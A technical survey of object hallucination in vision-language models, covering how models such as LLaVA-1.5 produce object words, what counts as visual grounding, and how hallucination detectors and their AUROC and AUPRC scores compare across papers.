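# Visual grounding of object mentions in vision-language models: evidence, internal signals and the limits of confidence

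## How does a vision-language model come to name an object?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes an image as input and generates text about it, such as a caption or an answer to a question. The text sometimes mentions objects that are not in the image, an error called object hallucination. In an example from *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025), a model's description of a birthday party photograph included a "dining table", but the photograph contained no table.

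Whether an object word came from the picture depends on how the model produced it, so this section follows one word through the model, using an invented example. The model is given a photograph of a bathroom and the instruction "Please describe the image in detail." So far it has written "The bathroom has a white sink below a mirror. On the counter stands a cup with a", and the next word it produces is "toothbrush".

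### From pixels to image tokens

Park and Li describe the usual layout of a VLM as three consecutive parts: an image encoder, a connector (or projector) and a language model. Most of the experiments on this subject include LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model. Its encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match images with their captions. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, raised the input size to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides this square into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. CLIP's layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch over a cup also carries some information about the counter around it.

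The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own word vectors have a different length and a different meaning. The projector converts them into the image tokens, one vector per patch, in the same space as the word vectors. The projector was a single matrix in the first LLaVA, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes, and is a small two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to VLMs, describes how the projector is trained. The first stage adjusts only the projector, keeping the encoder and the language model fixed, until the language model can reproduce captions from the projected vectors. Nobody labels a patch as "cup". If an image token ends up closely related to the word "cup", it is because the relation helped to predict captions.

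### One step of generation

The language model receives one sequence: a start token, the image tokens, the prompt, and the generated prefix, which is the text the model has already written. Text tokens are whole words or pieces of words. Each position in the sequence has a vector, called its hidden state, which every layer of the model updates. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the language model has 32 layers and the encoder has 24, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

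After the last layer the model takes the hidden state $h_t$ at the final position, the one that belongs to "a" in "a cup with a", and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_o$. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{image, prompt, prefix}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o h_t)$$

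Most of the experiments on object mentions use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) write the probability of the whole caption as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the image, the prompt and all earlier output. Once the model has generated "toothbrush", the word is part of the input for every later token, whether or not there was a toothbrush in the picture.

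The model computes the probability of "toothbrush" from the hidden state one position before it. The word gets its own hidden state only at the next step, when the model takes it as input. Methods based on the word's probability therefore use information from one step earlier than methods based on its hidden state.

An object name can also take up several tokens. Suppose the vocabulary splits "toothbrush" into "tooth" and "brush". After "tooth", the piece "brush" is likely whatever the image shows, so its probability says little about whether a toothbrush is there. This is a good reason to score the first piece, as *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) do. *HaloProbe* (2026) also aligns each word with its first piece for older models such as LLaVA.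 The drawback is that "tooth" also begins "toothpaste", so the first piece alone may not identify the object. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the confidence at the first piece but averages attention over all the pieces of the name.

### Attention, heads and sinks

Information moves between positions only through attention. The other component of each layer works on every position separately, as Hoang-Xuan and colleagues point out. So any influence the photograph has on "toothbrush" passed through attention, either directly or through positions in between.

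Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 per layer, or 1,024 in all. From each hidden state a head computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. For a position $o$, the head compares the query $q_o$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ up to and including $o$, and converts the results into weights:

$$\alpha_{o,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_o \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(q_o \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

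Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, and the sum feeds into the hidden state at $o$. A large weight on the image tokens that cover the cup means much of what the head passes on comes from those tokens, but we can't tell from the weight what they contain.

An attention head's weights always sum to one, so a token's weight can change even when its score doesn't. For example, if the only positions are the start token, an image token and an earlier word, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 before the softmax, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the image token's score drops to 0, the start token's weight rises to about 0.79.

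In real models, the start token takes a large share of the attention. It comes first, so every later position can attend to it, and it is the same for every image. Researchers call such a position an attention sink because it receives much attention without supplying relevant content. In one head that Yang and colleagues measured, names of objects that were in the picture gave the start token an average weight of 0.488, compared with 0.264 for all the image tokens together.

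Image tokens can also be attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that some image tokens draw high attention even though they are unrelated to the word in question, and that their hidden states have extreme values in the same dimensions as the start token's. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that these tokens are nearly the same from one photograph to the next, with a similarity above 0.95 before the first layer of the language model. Some of the attention to the image therefore goes to tokens that hold almost no information about that particular image.

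### Two routes to the same word

"Toothbrush" can become likely because of the photograph. Some patches show a thin handle and bristles, the corresponding image tokens carry this information, attention brings it to the final position, and the score for "toothbrush" goes up. The text can also raise the score, because cups on bathroom counters often hold toothbrushes, and a language model that had never received the photograph might well finish the sentence the same way. The output probability is a single number that combines both influences, so it is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

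Hoang-Xuan and colleagues estimate how much the photograph and the text each contribute to a prediction. They keep the prompt and the prefix, replace the photograph with each of a fixed set of other images (one for every object category in the dataset), and average the predictions. This average approximates what the model would predict from the text alone. Suppose, as a made-up example, that "toothbrush" has a probability of 0.70 with the real photograph and 0.65 on average with the others. Then the photograph contributed little, even if a toothbrush is plainly visible in it. If the average were 0.05, the photograph would have contributed most of the probability. With 80 object categories, the procedure needs 80 extra runs of the model, and 80 images are only a rough substitute for all possible images, so it is better suited to research than to practical checks.

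The two routes overlap, because attention to earlier words can also bring in visual information. By the time the model reaches "toothbrush", the hidden state at "cup" already contains information from the image tokens, as do the hidden states of the prompt, which follows the image in the sequence. The image route can still produce a false statement. In an example from Park and Li, the model reported a handbag in a photograph of a motorcycle, probably because the leather seat resembled one.

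### What a detector can read

In this literature, a hallucination detector scores each object mention by how likely the object is to be absent from the image. Detectors differ in how much access to the model they need.

Some methods for estimating the risk that a named object is not in the image use only the output probabilities. The simplest is negative log-likelihood, which assigns a higher risk to a less probable word. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. Other methods use internal signals. SVAR (Summed Visual Attention Ratio) adds up the attention from the word to the image tokens. Internal Confidence measures how strongly any image token predicts the word, using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. GLSim, Park and Li's method, compares the word's hidden state with those of the best-matching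 image tokens and of the last prompt token. Chen and colleagues call the output-only methods "black box" and the rest "white box".

In practice, token probabilities and internal signals differ mainly in who can access them. A company that offers a model over the internet can return token probabilities with each answer without exposing anything else. Attention weights and hidden states are available to whoever runs the model, and using them often adds little time. Lai and colleagues found that LLaVA took 1,870 milliseconds per description, to which SVAR added 13 milliseconds and GLSim 95. Memory use varies more. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues measured 16 gigabytes for entropy, 18 for SVAR, 19 for GLSim and 30 for Internal Confidence. The internals also supply far more numbers than the output probabilities do. The detector of Yang and colleagues uses 2,051 numbers per mention, of which three come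 from the output probabilities.

### How researchers score a detector

To test a detector, researchers have a model describe several thousand photographs and label each object mention as present or hallucinated. The labels usually come from CHAIR, a method that checks the caption's words against a list of objects in the image. The photographs usually come from MSCOCO, a collection annotated for 80 categories of everyday objects.

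The most common score is AUROC, the probability that the detector assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen hallucinated mention than to a randomly chosen present one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1, though most papers multiply by 100. Suppose the bathroom caption mentions five objects, and the soap and the toothbrush are not in the picture. A detector gives these risks: soap 0.9, towel 0.6, toothbrush 0.5, mirror 0.2, sink 0.1. It ranks five of the six pairs of absent and present objects correctly, and its one mistake is to put the towel above the toothbrush. The AUROC is 5/6, or 83, which is about what good detectors reach on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

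AUPRC, which some papers write AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. When the aim is to find hallucinations, recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags at a given threshold, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A detector that assigns risks at random has a precision equal to the share of hallucinations in the data, so the chance level depends on the data. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, it ranges from 15.1 for the model Gemma-4-E4B-it to 26.2 for InstructBLIP-7B. GLSim scores around two and a half times chance on both models, although its AUPRC is only 40.5 on Gemma, compared with 64.9 on InstructBLIP.

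AUPRC depends on which class is counted as positive, and papers differ on this. Chen and colleagues count hallucinated mentions as positive, while Park and Li state that a positive sample is a real object. Lai and colleagues adopt Park and Li's metrics, and their numbers make sense only if real objects are positive. AUROC is the same under either choice, provided the score is reversed along with the labels, but AUPRC can change. In the bathroom example, averaging the precision at each correct find gives 83 if the absent objects are positive and 92 if the present ones are, even though the detector and its scores are identical.

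The gap is much larger in real data, where present objects far outnumber absent ones. The table gives results for five detectors on LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of MSCOCO photographs.

| Detector | Reads | AUROC, Chen and colleagues | AUROC, Lai and colleagues | AUROC, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | AUPRC, hallucinated positive (Chen and colleagues) | AUPRC, present positive (Lai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
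| Negative log-likelihood | output probabilities | 72.4 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 47.2 | 84.2 |
| Entropy | output probabilities | 73.4 | 63.3 | 71.7 | 46.4 | 82.2 |
| Internal Confidence | hidden states | 78.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 57.5 | 91.2 |
| SVAR | attention | 81.1 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 51.9 | 91.3 |
| GLSim | hidden states | 83.5 | 83.2 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 93.8 |

GLSim has almost the same AUROC in the first two columns, but its AUPRC is 60.7 in one paper and 93.8 in the other. Chance is 25.1 for the first figure and about 78 for the second, because Lai and colleagues found that 22.34% of LLaVA's object mentions were hallucinated and the rest were real. Entropy's 82.2 is therefore barely better than chance. Adjusting for chance doesn't make the figures comparable either, since GLSim gets 48% of the way from chance to a perfect score under one convention and 72% under the other. Equally good detectors may therefore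 have AUPRCs in the fifties and in the nineties.

AUROC is safer to compare, but the table shows that rankings by AUROC also change between papers. GLSim leads in two of the papers and comes fourth of these five in Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' comparison, on the same model and the same collection of photographs. Differences in image samples, prompts, settings and label cleaning could all contribute. The decoding rule probably matters less, because GLSim's score stayed between 64.1 and 65.8 when Hoang-Xuan and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with three alternatives. A difference of a few points between detectors is informative mainly when one team ran both under the same conditions.

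## What does it mean for an object mention to be visually grounded?

Suppose the bathroom photograph does show a toothbrush in the cup. The model is then correct to mention it, but it might have written "toothbrush" for any picture of a bathroom counter. Researchers use "grounded" for at least four different requirements, and whether this mention counts as grounded depends on which one we apply.

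Presence means that there is a toothbrush in the picture. It is the easiest to check, because a person can look at the photograph without knowing anything about the model. Localisation means that the model can tie the word to the right region, for example by drawing a box around the toothbrush when asked. Image dependence means that the model would have been less likely to write the word without this photograph. Object dependence is stricter, because the toothbrush itself must have made the word more likely, rather than the sink, the tiles or the cup.

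A mention can depend on the image without being visually grounded. In an example from *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model mentioned a "ski" for a skateboarding photograph that contained no ski. Poles and the person's movement in the image had made the word likely.

A mention is fully grounded when the object is present in the image and the mention depends on that object. Localisation is useful evidence of grounding, but it is a separate ability.

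### Pointing to an object and using it

Research on tying phrases to image regions is called phrase grounding. Kojima, Averbuch-Elor and Artzi (2023) asked whether models that solve a visual task can also locate the things the task description mentions, in *A Joint Study of Phrase Grounding and Task Performance*. In one of their three benchmarks, the model reads a caption and picks the matching photograph out of six. They also had the model mark the region for each phrase in the caption, and scored its overlap with the correct region as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged over phrases.

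One model, ViLT-Aligner, had already been trained on phrase-and-region data from several collections, including the one behind this benchmark. After further training on the task alone, it chose the right photograph 63.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Its average overlap was only 4.7 out of 100, and the correlation between locating the phrases and choosing correctly was 0.02. When the researchers added the benchmark's region annotations to this training, the overlap rose to 41.0 and the correlation to 0.85, but accuracy rose only to 65.9%.

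The first version contained some information about where things were, though far less than after direct training. Its overlap had been 15.1 before the task training, which did not involve marking regions, so it may have lost some of its ability to mark them while keeping information about where things were. To check this, Kojima and colleagues trained a simple linear readout on the model's internal activations, and the readout reached an overlap of 20.3.

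These were small, specialised models, and the phrases came from the input, whereas a VLM writes its own. But this is an early study showing that a model can succeed at a visual task without correctly localising the relevant objects. Conversely, a VLM that wrote "toothbrush" only because the word often appears in similar text may still draw an accurate box around the toothbrush when asked for it afterwards.

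### The lucky guess

Crossing presence with the source of the word gives four cases.

| | Image details that look like the object produced the word | The scene or the earlier text produced the word |
|---|---|---|
| **Object present** | Grounded mention: the model picked up the handle and bristles | Lucky guess: there is a toothbrush, but the model would have written the word anyway |
| **Object absent** | Misrecognition: a leather motorcycle seat becomes a "handbag" | Failed guess: the model adds a toothbrush to a bathroom that has none |

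The lucky guess is correct but ungrounded. It can come from the same expectation about bathrooms and the same preceding words as the failed guess, and differ only in what is in the cup. A signal that reflects how the model arrived at the word should therefore treat the two guesses alike, even though only one is correct.

A lucky guess does no harm to someone who only wants an accurate caption of this one photograph. It becomes a problem when people take the model's accuracy as a sign that it will notice an unusual object, such as a screwdriver in the cup on a bathroom counter.

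### How much did the photograph add?

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use Bayes' rule to separate the contribution of the text from that of the image. Write $o$ for the object word, $I$ for the image and $c$ for the text so far, meaning the prompt and the generated prefix. Bayes' rule says that $p(o \mid I, c)$ equals $p(o \mid c)$ multiplied by $p(I \mid o, c) / p(I \mid c)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

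$$\log p(o \mid I, c) = \underbrace{\log p(o \mid c)}_{\text{prefix support}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(I \mid o, c)}{p(I \mid c)}}_{\text{image gain}}$$

The image gain compares how probable this photograph is if the text continues with $o$ and how probable it is given the text alone. A VLM doesn't assign probabilities to photographs, but rearranging the equation avoids the need for them:

$$\text{image gain} = \log p(o \mid I, c) - \log p(o \mid c)$$

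This difference is the conditional pointwise mutual information between the image and the word. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and a gain of 0.69 nats means the photograph doubled the word's probability.

Consider two hypothetical mentions that each have a probability of 0.60 when the model has the photograph. Without the photograph, the first has a probability of 0.55, so its gain is $\ln(0.60/0.55)$, or 0.09 nats. The second has a probability of 0.02 without the photograph, so its gain is 3.4 nats. The model is equally confident of both words, but almost all the support for the first comes from the text, while most of the support for the second comes from the photograph. The gain can also be negative. If a word's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60 when the photograph is added, the photograph has made the word less likely, but the model may still write it.

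The prefix limits how large the gain can be. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the gain is at most $-\log p(o \mid c)$. After "she swings her racket at a tennis", the word "ball" might have a probability of 0.95 from the text alone, which leaves room for a gain of only 0.05 nats even if the ball is in the middle of the picture. Either the text or the image would have been enough to support the word here. The word "racket" may itself have come from the photograph, in which case some of the prefix's support is indirect visual information. A small gain therefore shows that the photograph made little difference at this step, but the model may still have registered the ball.

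Conversely, a large gain doesn't show that the object is in the image. Suppose the caption has just begun, and a photograph of a bathroom raises the probability of "toothbrush" from 0.001 to 0.05. That is a gain of 3.9 nats, yet the photograph may not contain a toothbrush. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call this source confounding, meaning that a word has strong support but the strength doesn't show where the support came from. The gain measures image dependence, and measuring object dependence requires something more specific. Their detector uses signals inside the model as proxies for both sources of support instead of estimating the two probabilities.

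Measuring $p(o \mid c)$ is also difficult in practice, because it requires running the model without the photograph, and different ways of doing that can give different results. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues averaged over other photographs, as the previous section described. Other researchers use a blank image or no image.

### Testing dependence by changing the picture

The most direct way to test whether a word depends on the picture is to change the picture, keep the text fixed and see how the word is affected. The experiments differ mainly in what they change about the picture.

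Chen and colleagues feed the model its original caption with a blank grey image in place of the photograph, then check whether it still predicts the same token at each hallucinated object. If it does, the text alone was enough to produce the word. If the prediction changes, the photograph mattered, but the test doesn't show which part of it did. The researchers note that some errors in this second group may still come partly from language. They apply the test to hallucinated mentions, but it would work equally well on correct ones. A correct word that the model still predicts with the blank image may be a lucky guess, but as in the tennis ball problem, the image may also have supported the word even though the text was sufficient to produce it.

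Hasanebrahimi and colleagues checked their detector with shuffled image patches as well as a blank image. Shuffling is the gentler change, as it keeps colours and textures but breaks up shapes and layout. If a word disappears under shuffling, it depended on how the patches were arranged, which could be the outline of the object or the general look of the room. A word that disappears only with the blank image depended on local detail or the overall mix of colours.

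Neither test isolates the object. To isolate it, researchers have to remove the evidence for that object and leave the rest of the scene alone. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking*, using questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. They used only questions where the right answer was yes. Seven models answered yes to between 93% and 99% of the original questions. They still answered yes to between 67% and 94% when the object's pixels were painted black, and to between 44% and 84% when a black box covered the whole area.

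Lan and colleagues suggest that the surrounding scene may be enough to support the answer. Another possibility is that a black shape with the outline of a toothbrush still looks like a toothbrush. The box hides the outline but also more of the surroundings, so the lower figures for the box are consistent with both explanations.

Deleting image tokens at random is a much weaker test. When Lan and colleagues removed 75% of them, the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. They point out that the encoder has already mixed information between patches before the tokens are deleted. The remaining quarter may be enough to recognise a large object.

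#### Are altered images a fair test?

Models learn from ordinary photographs, few of which have a black rectangle in the middle or are uniformly grey. When a model changes its answer on such an image, it may be reacting to the unusual input rather than to the missing evidence.

An audit of chest X-ray models gives this objection some support. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about medical findings and removed or replaced the X-ray. With no image, the model Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes to 30.5% of the questions and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. With random noise or a photograph of a cat, it answered no every time, so it kept only the correct answers that were already "no". Another model, Gemma-4-26B, often refused to answer when given the cat photograph, on the grounds that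 there was no chest. All of these conditions remove the medical evidence, but how a model responds without it depends heavily on which condition is used.

Using a sham mask as a control addresses part of the objection. Yang and colleagues took 180 mentions of objects that were in the picture, covering all 80 MSCOCO categories. They made two versions of each photograph, one with a mask over the object and one with a mask of the same area over something else, and kept the caption the same. Both versions contain an unnatural patch of the same size, so subtracting one result from the other should largely cancel the model's response to the patch itself. The researchers used this comparison to study attention inside the model, and a later section covers the results.

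The cancellation isn't perfect, because a patch over the main subject may disturb the model more than a patch over empty wall, whatever the subject is. Lotfinia and colleagues reduced this problem by using two sham positions, one in the corner of the X-ray and one at an anatomically matched place. Even a well-placed sham can't fully reproduce the effect of a patch exactly where the rest of the scene suggests an object should be.

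Replacing the object avoids leaving a hole in the image. Lan and colleagues had an image generator swap the object for an unrelated one, so that the right answer became no. Six models still answered yes to between 27% and 63% of the questions, with LLaVA-1.5-7B at the top of that range. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring object dependence, because the edited picture looks more like an ordinary photograph and keeps the rest of the scene. But it depends on the editing, since some of the "yes" answers are reasonable if the generator leaves behind a reflection or part of the original object.

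Lotfinia and colleagues also tested the models without altering any images, by substituting another patient's X-ray. In one swap the new X-ray had the same label for the finding, and in the other it had the opposite label. A model that uses the relevant evidence should mostly keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. Four of the eight systems did so to some extent, changing 18% to 26% of their correct answers after a same-label swap and 48% to 60% after an opposite-label swap. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 13.6% and 15.0% respectively, so its answers varied with the image but depended little on the finding's label. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question.

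The same-label swap serves the same purpose here as a sham mask, since it measures how much an answer changes just because the picture is different. The method suits X-rays, which all show roughly the same thing, but in captioning, a different photograph would usually contradict the words the model has already written.

### What the labels record

Intervening on every mention takes a lot of work, and most studies of object hallucination use CHAIR labels instead. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, matches the caption's words to object categories and counts a mention as hallucinated if the image's annotations don't include its category. It also gives the share of object mentions that are hallucinated and the share of captions (or sentences) that contain at least one hallucinated mention.

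CHAIR matches words without considering their context. It can count "orange" in "an orange cat" as a mention of the fruit and, if the annotations include no orange, as a hallucinated object. Chen and colleagues removed "orange" from their main results for this reason, and report that their conclusions hold with the word left in. CHAIR is also limited by its list of categories. With the usual 80 MSCOCO categories, it can score the sink, the cup and the toothbrush in the bathroom caption, but not the mirror or the counter. And if an annotator overlooked a small toothbrush, CHAIR counts a correct mention of it as an error.

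Random mistakes in the labels make every detector look worse than it is. Suppose a share $a$ of the "hallucinated" labels and a share $b$ of the "present" labels are wrong, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With 10% of the first kind and 2% of the second, a detector whose true AUROC is 0.90 would score 0.85. Mistakes like "orange" are more harmful because they aren't random. The same word is mislabeled in the same way each time, so a detector trained on such labels can learn the mistake.

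Later methods address some of these problems. ALOHa, which Petryk and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to pick out the objects in a caption and compares their meaning with that of reference objects, so it doesn't need a fixed list of words. AMBER is a benchmark with its own annotated images. According to Lan and colleagues, it reports both the CHAIR rate and coverage, the share of the annotated content that the description mentions. Coverage matters because a model can avoid hallucinations by saying very little. AMBER also counts how often the model names objects from a prepared list of things people might wrongly imagine in the scene, which comes a little closer to explaining why an error occurred.

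But all three check only whether the object is in the image, so they can't distinguish a grounded mention from a lucky guess. Much of the literature still calls any mention that passes "grounded". Hasanebrahimi and colleagues label mentions as "grounded or hallucinated" by matching them against annotated object lists, even though their paper is about where support for a word comes from. Yang and colleagues fit their detector to CHAIR labels and call its output the risk of visual ungrounding.

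If 20% of the mentions of present objects are lucky guesses and all the hallucinated mentions are failed guesses, a perfect detector of object dependence would give both kinds of guess the same high risk, because the model produced them in the same way. Its AUROC against presence labels would then be 90, not 100, and a detector that had learned some shortcut for predicting presence could beat it. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore evidence that a signal predicts whether the object is there, but only indirect evidence that it tracks whether the model used the image.

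### How common are correct answers without evidence?

How much this matters depends on how often models guess correctly. The best recent figures come from question answering, where it is easy to score a model's answer and withhold the evidence.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) presents visual evidence in layers and checks whether a model gives the correct answer before the layer that supports it arrives. Average accuracy was 0.401, but it fell to 0.287 when the researchers counted only answers given after the evidence, so 28% of the correct answers came before it. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, accuracy fell from 0.830 to 0.588. The test is unusually clean because an answer can't depend on a layer that hasn't arrived, although earlier layers may have provided useful context.

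In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models on six visual benchmarks without the images and without telling the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading multimodal models, and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

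The 70% to 80% is a ratio of two accuracies, not the share of answers that are lucky guesses, and random guessing contributes to both accuracies. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model with 60% accuracy with images and 50% without them would keep 83% of its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than chance. Asadi and colleagues show that models can pass the benchmarks largely from text, but a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one.

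The X-ray audit shows how much the choice of questions can distort the result. On a set of questions where every finding was present, a text-only model scored 91.8% by nearly always answering yes, beating all the multimodal systems that used the image. On the full set it scored 55.3%, still higher than two systems that received the X-rays.

A question usually reveals more about the answer than a request to describe a picture does, because it names the object or finding and often limits the possible answers. The share of lucky guesses among object mentions in captions could therefore be quite different from any of these figures. It could be higher late in a long caption, where the model can guess from the text it has already written. A model's confidence isn't an easy way to identify these guesses either. Lotfinia and colleagues found that models were no more confident in correct answers that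 depended on the marked region of the X-ray than in correct answers that didn't.

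## Why can a model be confident of an object that is not there?

A VLM computes a probability for every word it writes, so the easiest way to look for hallucinated objects is to check for object words with a low probability. This catches some hallucinations but misses many, because the model often gives a high probability to the name of an object that isn't in the picture.

### Three measures of confidence

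Suppose a model has written "A laptop sits on the desk, and in front of the desk is a" and, for the next token, assigns a probability of 0.60 to "chair", 0.20 to "lamp", 0.10 to "person", and 0.05 each to "rug" and "bed". Greedy decoding picks "chair".

The log probability of the word is ln 0.60, or −0.51. The negative log-likelihood is the same number with its sign reversed, here 0.51.

The formula for entropy adds up a term for every word in the vocabulary:

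$$H = -\sum_w p(w) \log p(w)$$

Here it is 1.16 nats. It would be 0 if "chair" had all the probability, and 1.61 if the five words were equally likely.

The top-two margin is the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens, here 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. A small margin means that the second token was almost as probable as the first.

Log probability depends on which word the model wrote, while entropy and margin depend only on the distribution. The difference matters little under greedy decoding, which writes the most probable token at each step. It matters more under beam search, which keeps several partial captions and finally picks the one with the highest total probability. A word in that caption may not have been the most probable at its step. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues switched LLaVA-1.5-7B from greedy decoding to a beam of two, the AUROC of negative log-likelihood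 fell from 70.3 to 59.4, while that of entropy fell only from 71.4 to 71.1.

All three numbers measure how well the next token fits the image, the prompt and the prefix together, so they can change even if the image stays the same. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, the object scored as more likely to be hallucinated by negative log-likelihood, probably because the word had less text to fit.

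### A likely word and a likely object

The 0.60 is the probability that the next token is "chair", which can be much lower or much higher than the probability that there is a chair in the picture.

Confidence can be too low because several words compete to describe the same thing. Suppose the probabilities were 0.35 for "chair", 0.30 for "seat", 0.20 for "lamp", 0.10 for "person" and 0.05 for "rug". The total probability of something to sit on has risen from 0.60 to 0.65. But the log probability of "chair" has fallen to −1.05, the entropy has risen to 1.43 nats and the margin has shrunk to 0.05, so the chair looks riskier than before on all three measures.

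Probability is also split among different true sentences. After "The room contains a", a model might give 0.25 each to "desk", "bed", "lamp" and "chair", all of which are visible. Any of the four would be correct, but each has a low probability and the margin between the top two is zero. If the chair in front of the laptop desk, which had a probability of 0.60, was a hallucination, ranking mentions by confidence would rate that false mention as safer than any of these four true ones.

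A model can assign too high a probability to an absent object because the preceding text already requires the model to name something. After "in front of the desk is a", the model could write "patch of bare floor", but captions rarely mention what is missing, so most of the probability goes to objects even if nothing is there. If the text ends in "a swivel", "chair" may have a probability of 0.98 with almost any photograph.

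This is a little surprising, because a perfect predictor of truthful captions would not have the second problem. Every truthful caption that names a chair describes a photograph with a chair in it, so the predictor could never give the word "chair" a higher probability than it gives to a chair being there. A high probability for "chair" would then be good evidence that the photograph contains one.

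Real VLMs fall short of this partly because they don't fully use the image, and partly because the prefix is their own output. A truthful caption that has reached "a swivel" almost certainly describes a picture with a swivel chair. If the model wrote "swivel" by mistake, "chair" still gets nearly the same high probability, even though "swivel" is no longer evidence about the picture.

Yang and colleagues use the term "confident visual ungrounding" for cases where a model confidently names an object without enough visual support. The object is often one that would be expected in the scene. In examples from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, a model mentioned a clock on a church-like building that had none, and a sandwich in a breakfast scene without one.

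### How many hallucinations does confidence find?

Yang and colleagues tested entropy, margin and log probability together on more than 4,000 object mentions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and reached an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.73. In their ablation, a classifier fitted to labelled mentions scored 0.702 with these three inputs. Entropy alone does about as well on the same model in other studies, so the three measures seem to contain largely the same information, which is unsurprising because they all summarise the same distribution.

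For example, suppose that a fifth of all mentions are hallucinated, that the AUROC is 0.72, and that the risk scores of present and absent objects follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the present objects would then catch about 32% of the hallucinated ones. Out of 1,000 mentions, it would flag 65 correctly and 80 wrongly.

Published average AUROCs differ considerably. On MSCOCO photographs, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report averages of 60.3 for entropy and 63.0 for negative log-likelihood over their four main models, and 68.2 and 66.4 over four others. Chen and colleagues report 71.9 and 70.3 over six models. The results for individual models explain much of the gap.

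| Model | Log-likelihood, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Entropy, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Log-likelihood, Chen and colleagues | Entropy, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.1 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 65.3 | 65.8 | 81.1 | 82.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 59.0 | 58.3 | – | – |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57.6 | 45.8 | – | – |
| Shikra | 66.7 | 69.2 | – | – |
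| InternVL3 | 64.3 | 64.4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.5 | 68.1 | – | – |
| Qwen3VL-8B | – | – | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | – | – | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | – | – | 65.4 | 67.3 |

The two teams' results nearly match for both LLaVA-1.5 models, and all results for the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models are between 64 and 69. The lower averages are mostly due to LLaVA-NeXT and MiniGPT-4, which only one team tested, and the higher averages are due in large part to InstructBLIP.

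The main disagreement is on InstructBLIP, where the results differ by about 16 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even the smaller sample has 556 hallucinated and 1,582 present mentions, which keeps the standard error to about 1.4 points. The hallucination rate is 26% in both studies, and both used greedy decoding with almost the same prompt. The remaining possible causes are the exact model version, the processing of the captions or the code that computes the scores. Detectors that use internal signals also score lower on this model in the study by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, but only by about 3 to 11 points.

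Confidence is also less stable across datasets. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, entropy's score fell from 71.4 on MSCOCO to 53.1 on Pascal VOC, which has 20 object categories instead of 80. The score of GLSim, which compares hidden states, fell only from 84.1 to 80.3. On LLaVA-NeXT, entropy's score rose from 58.3 on MSCOCO to 62.4 on Pascal VOC, so Pascal VOC doesn't lower it for every model.

#### Can confidence be worse than chance?

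*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. The paper proposes a contrast score, the word's log probability with the image minus its log probability with the visual features set to zero. This is one way to estimate the image gain from the previous section. On captions of 50 MSCOCO photographs, the contrast score had an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.380 for entropy and 0.401 for the highest token probability.

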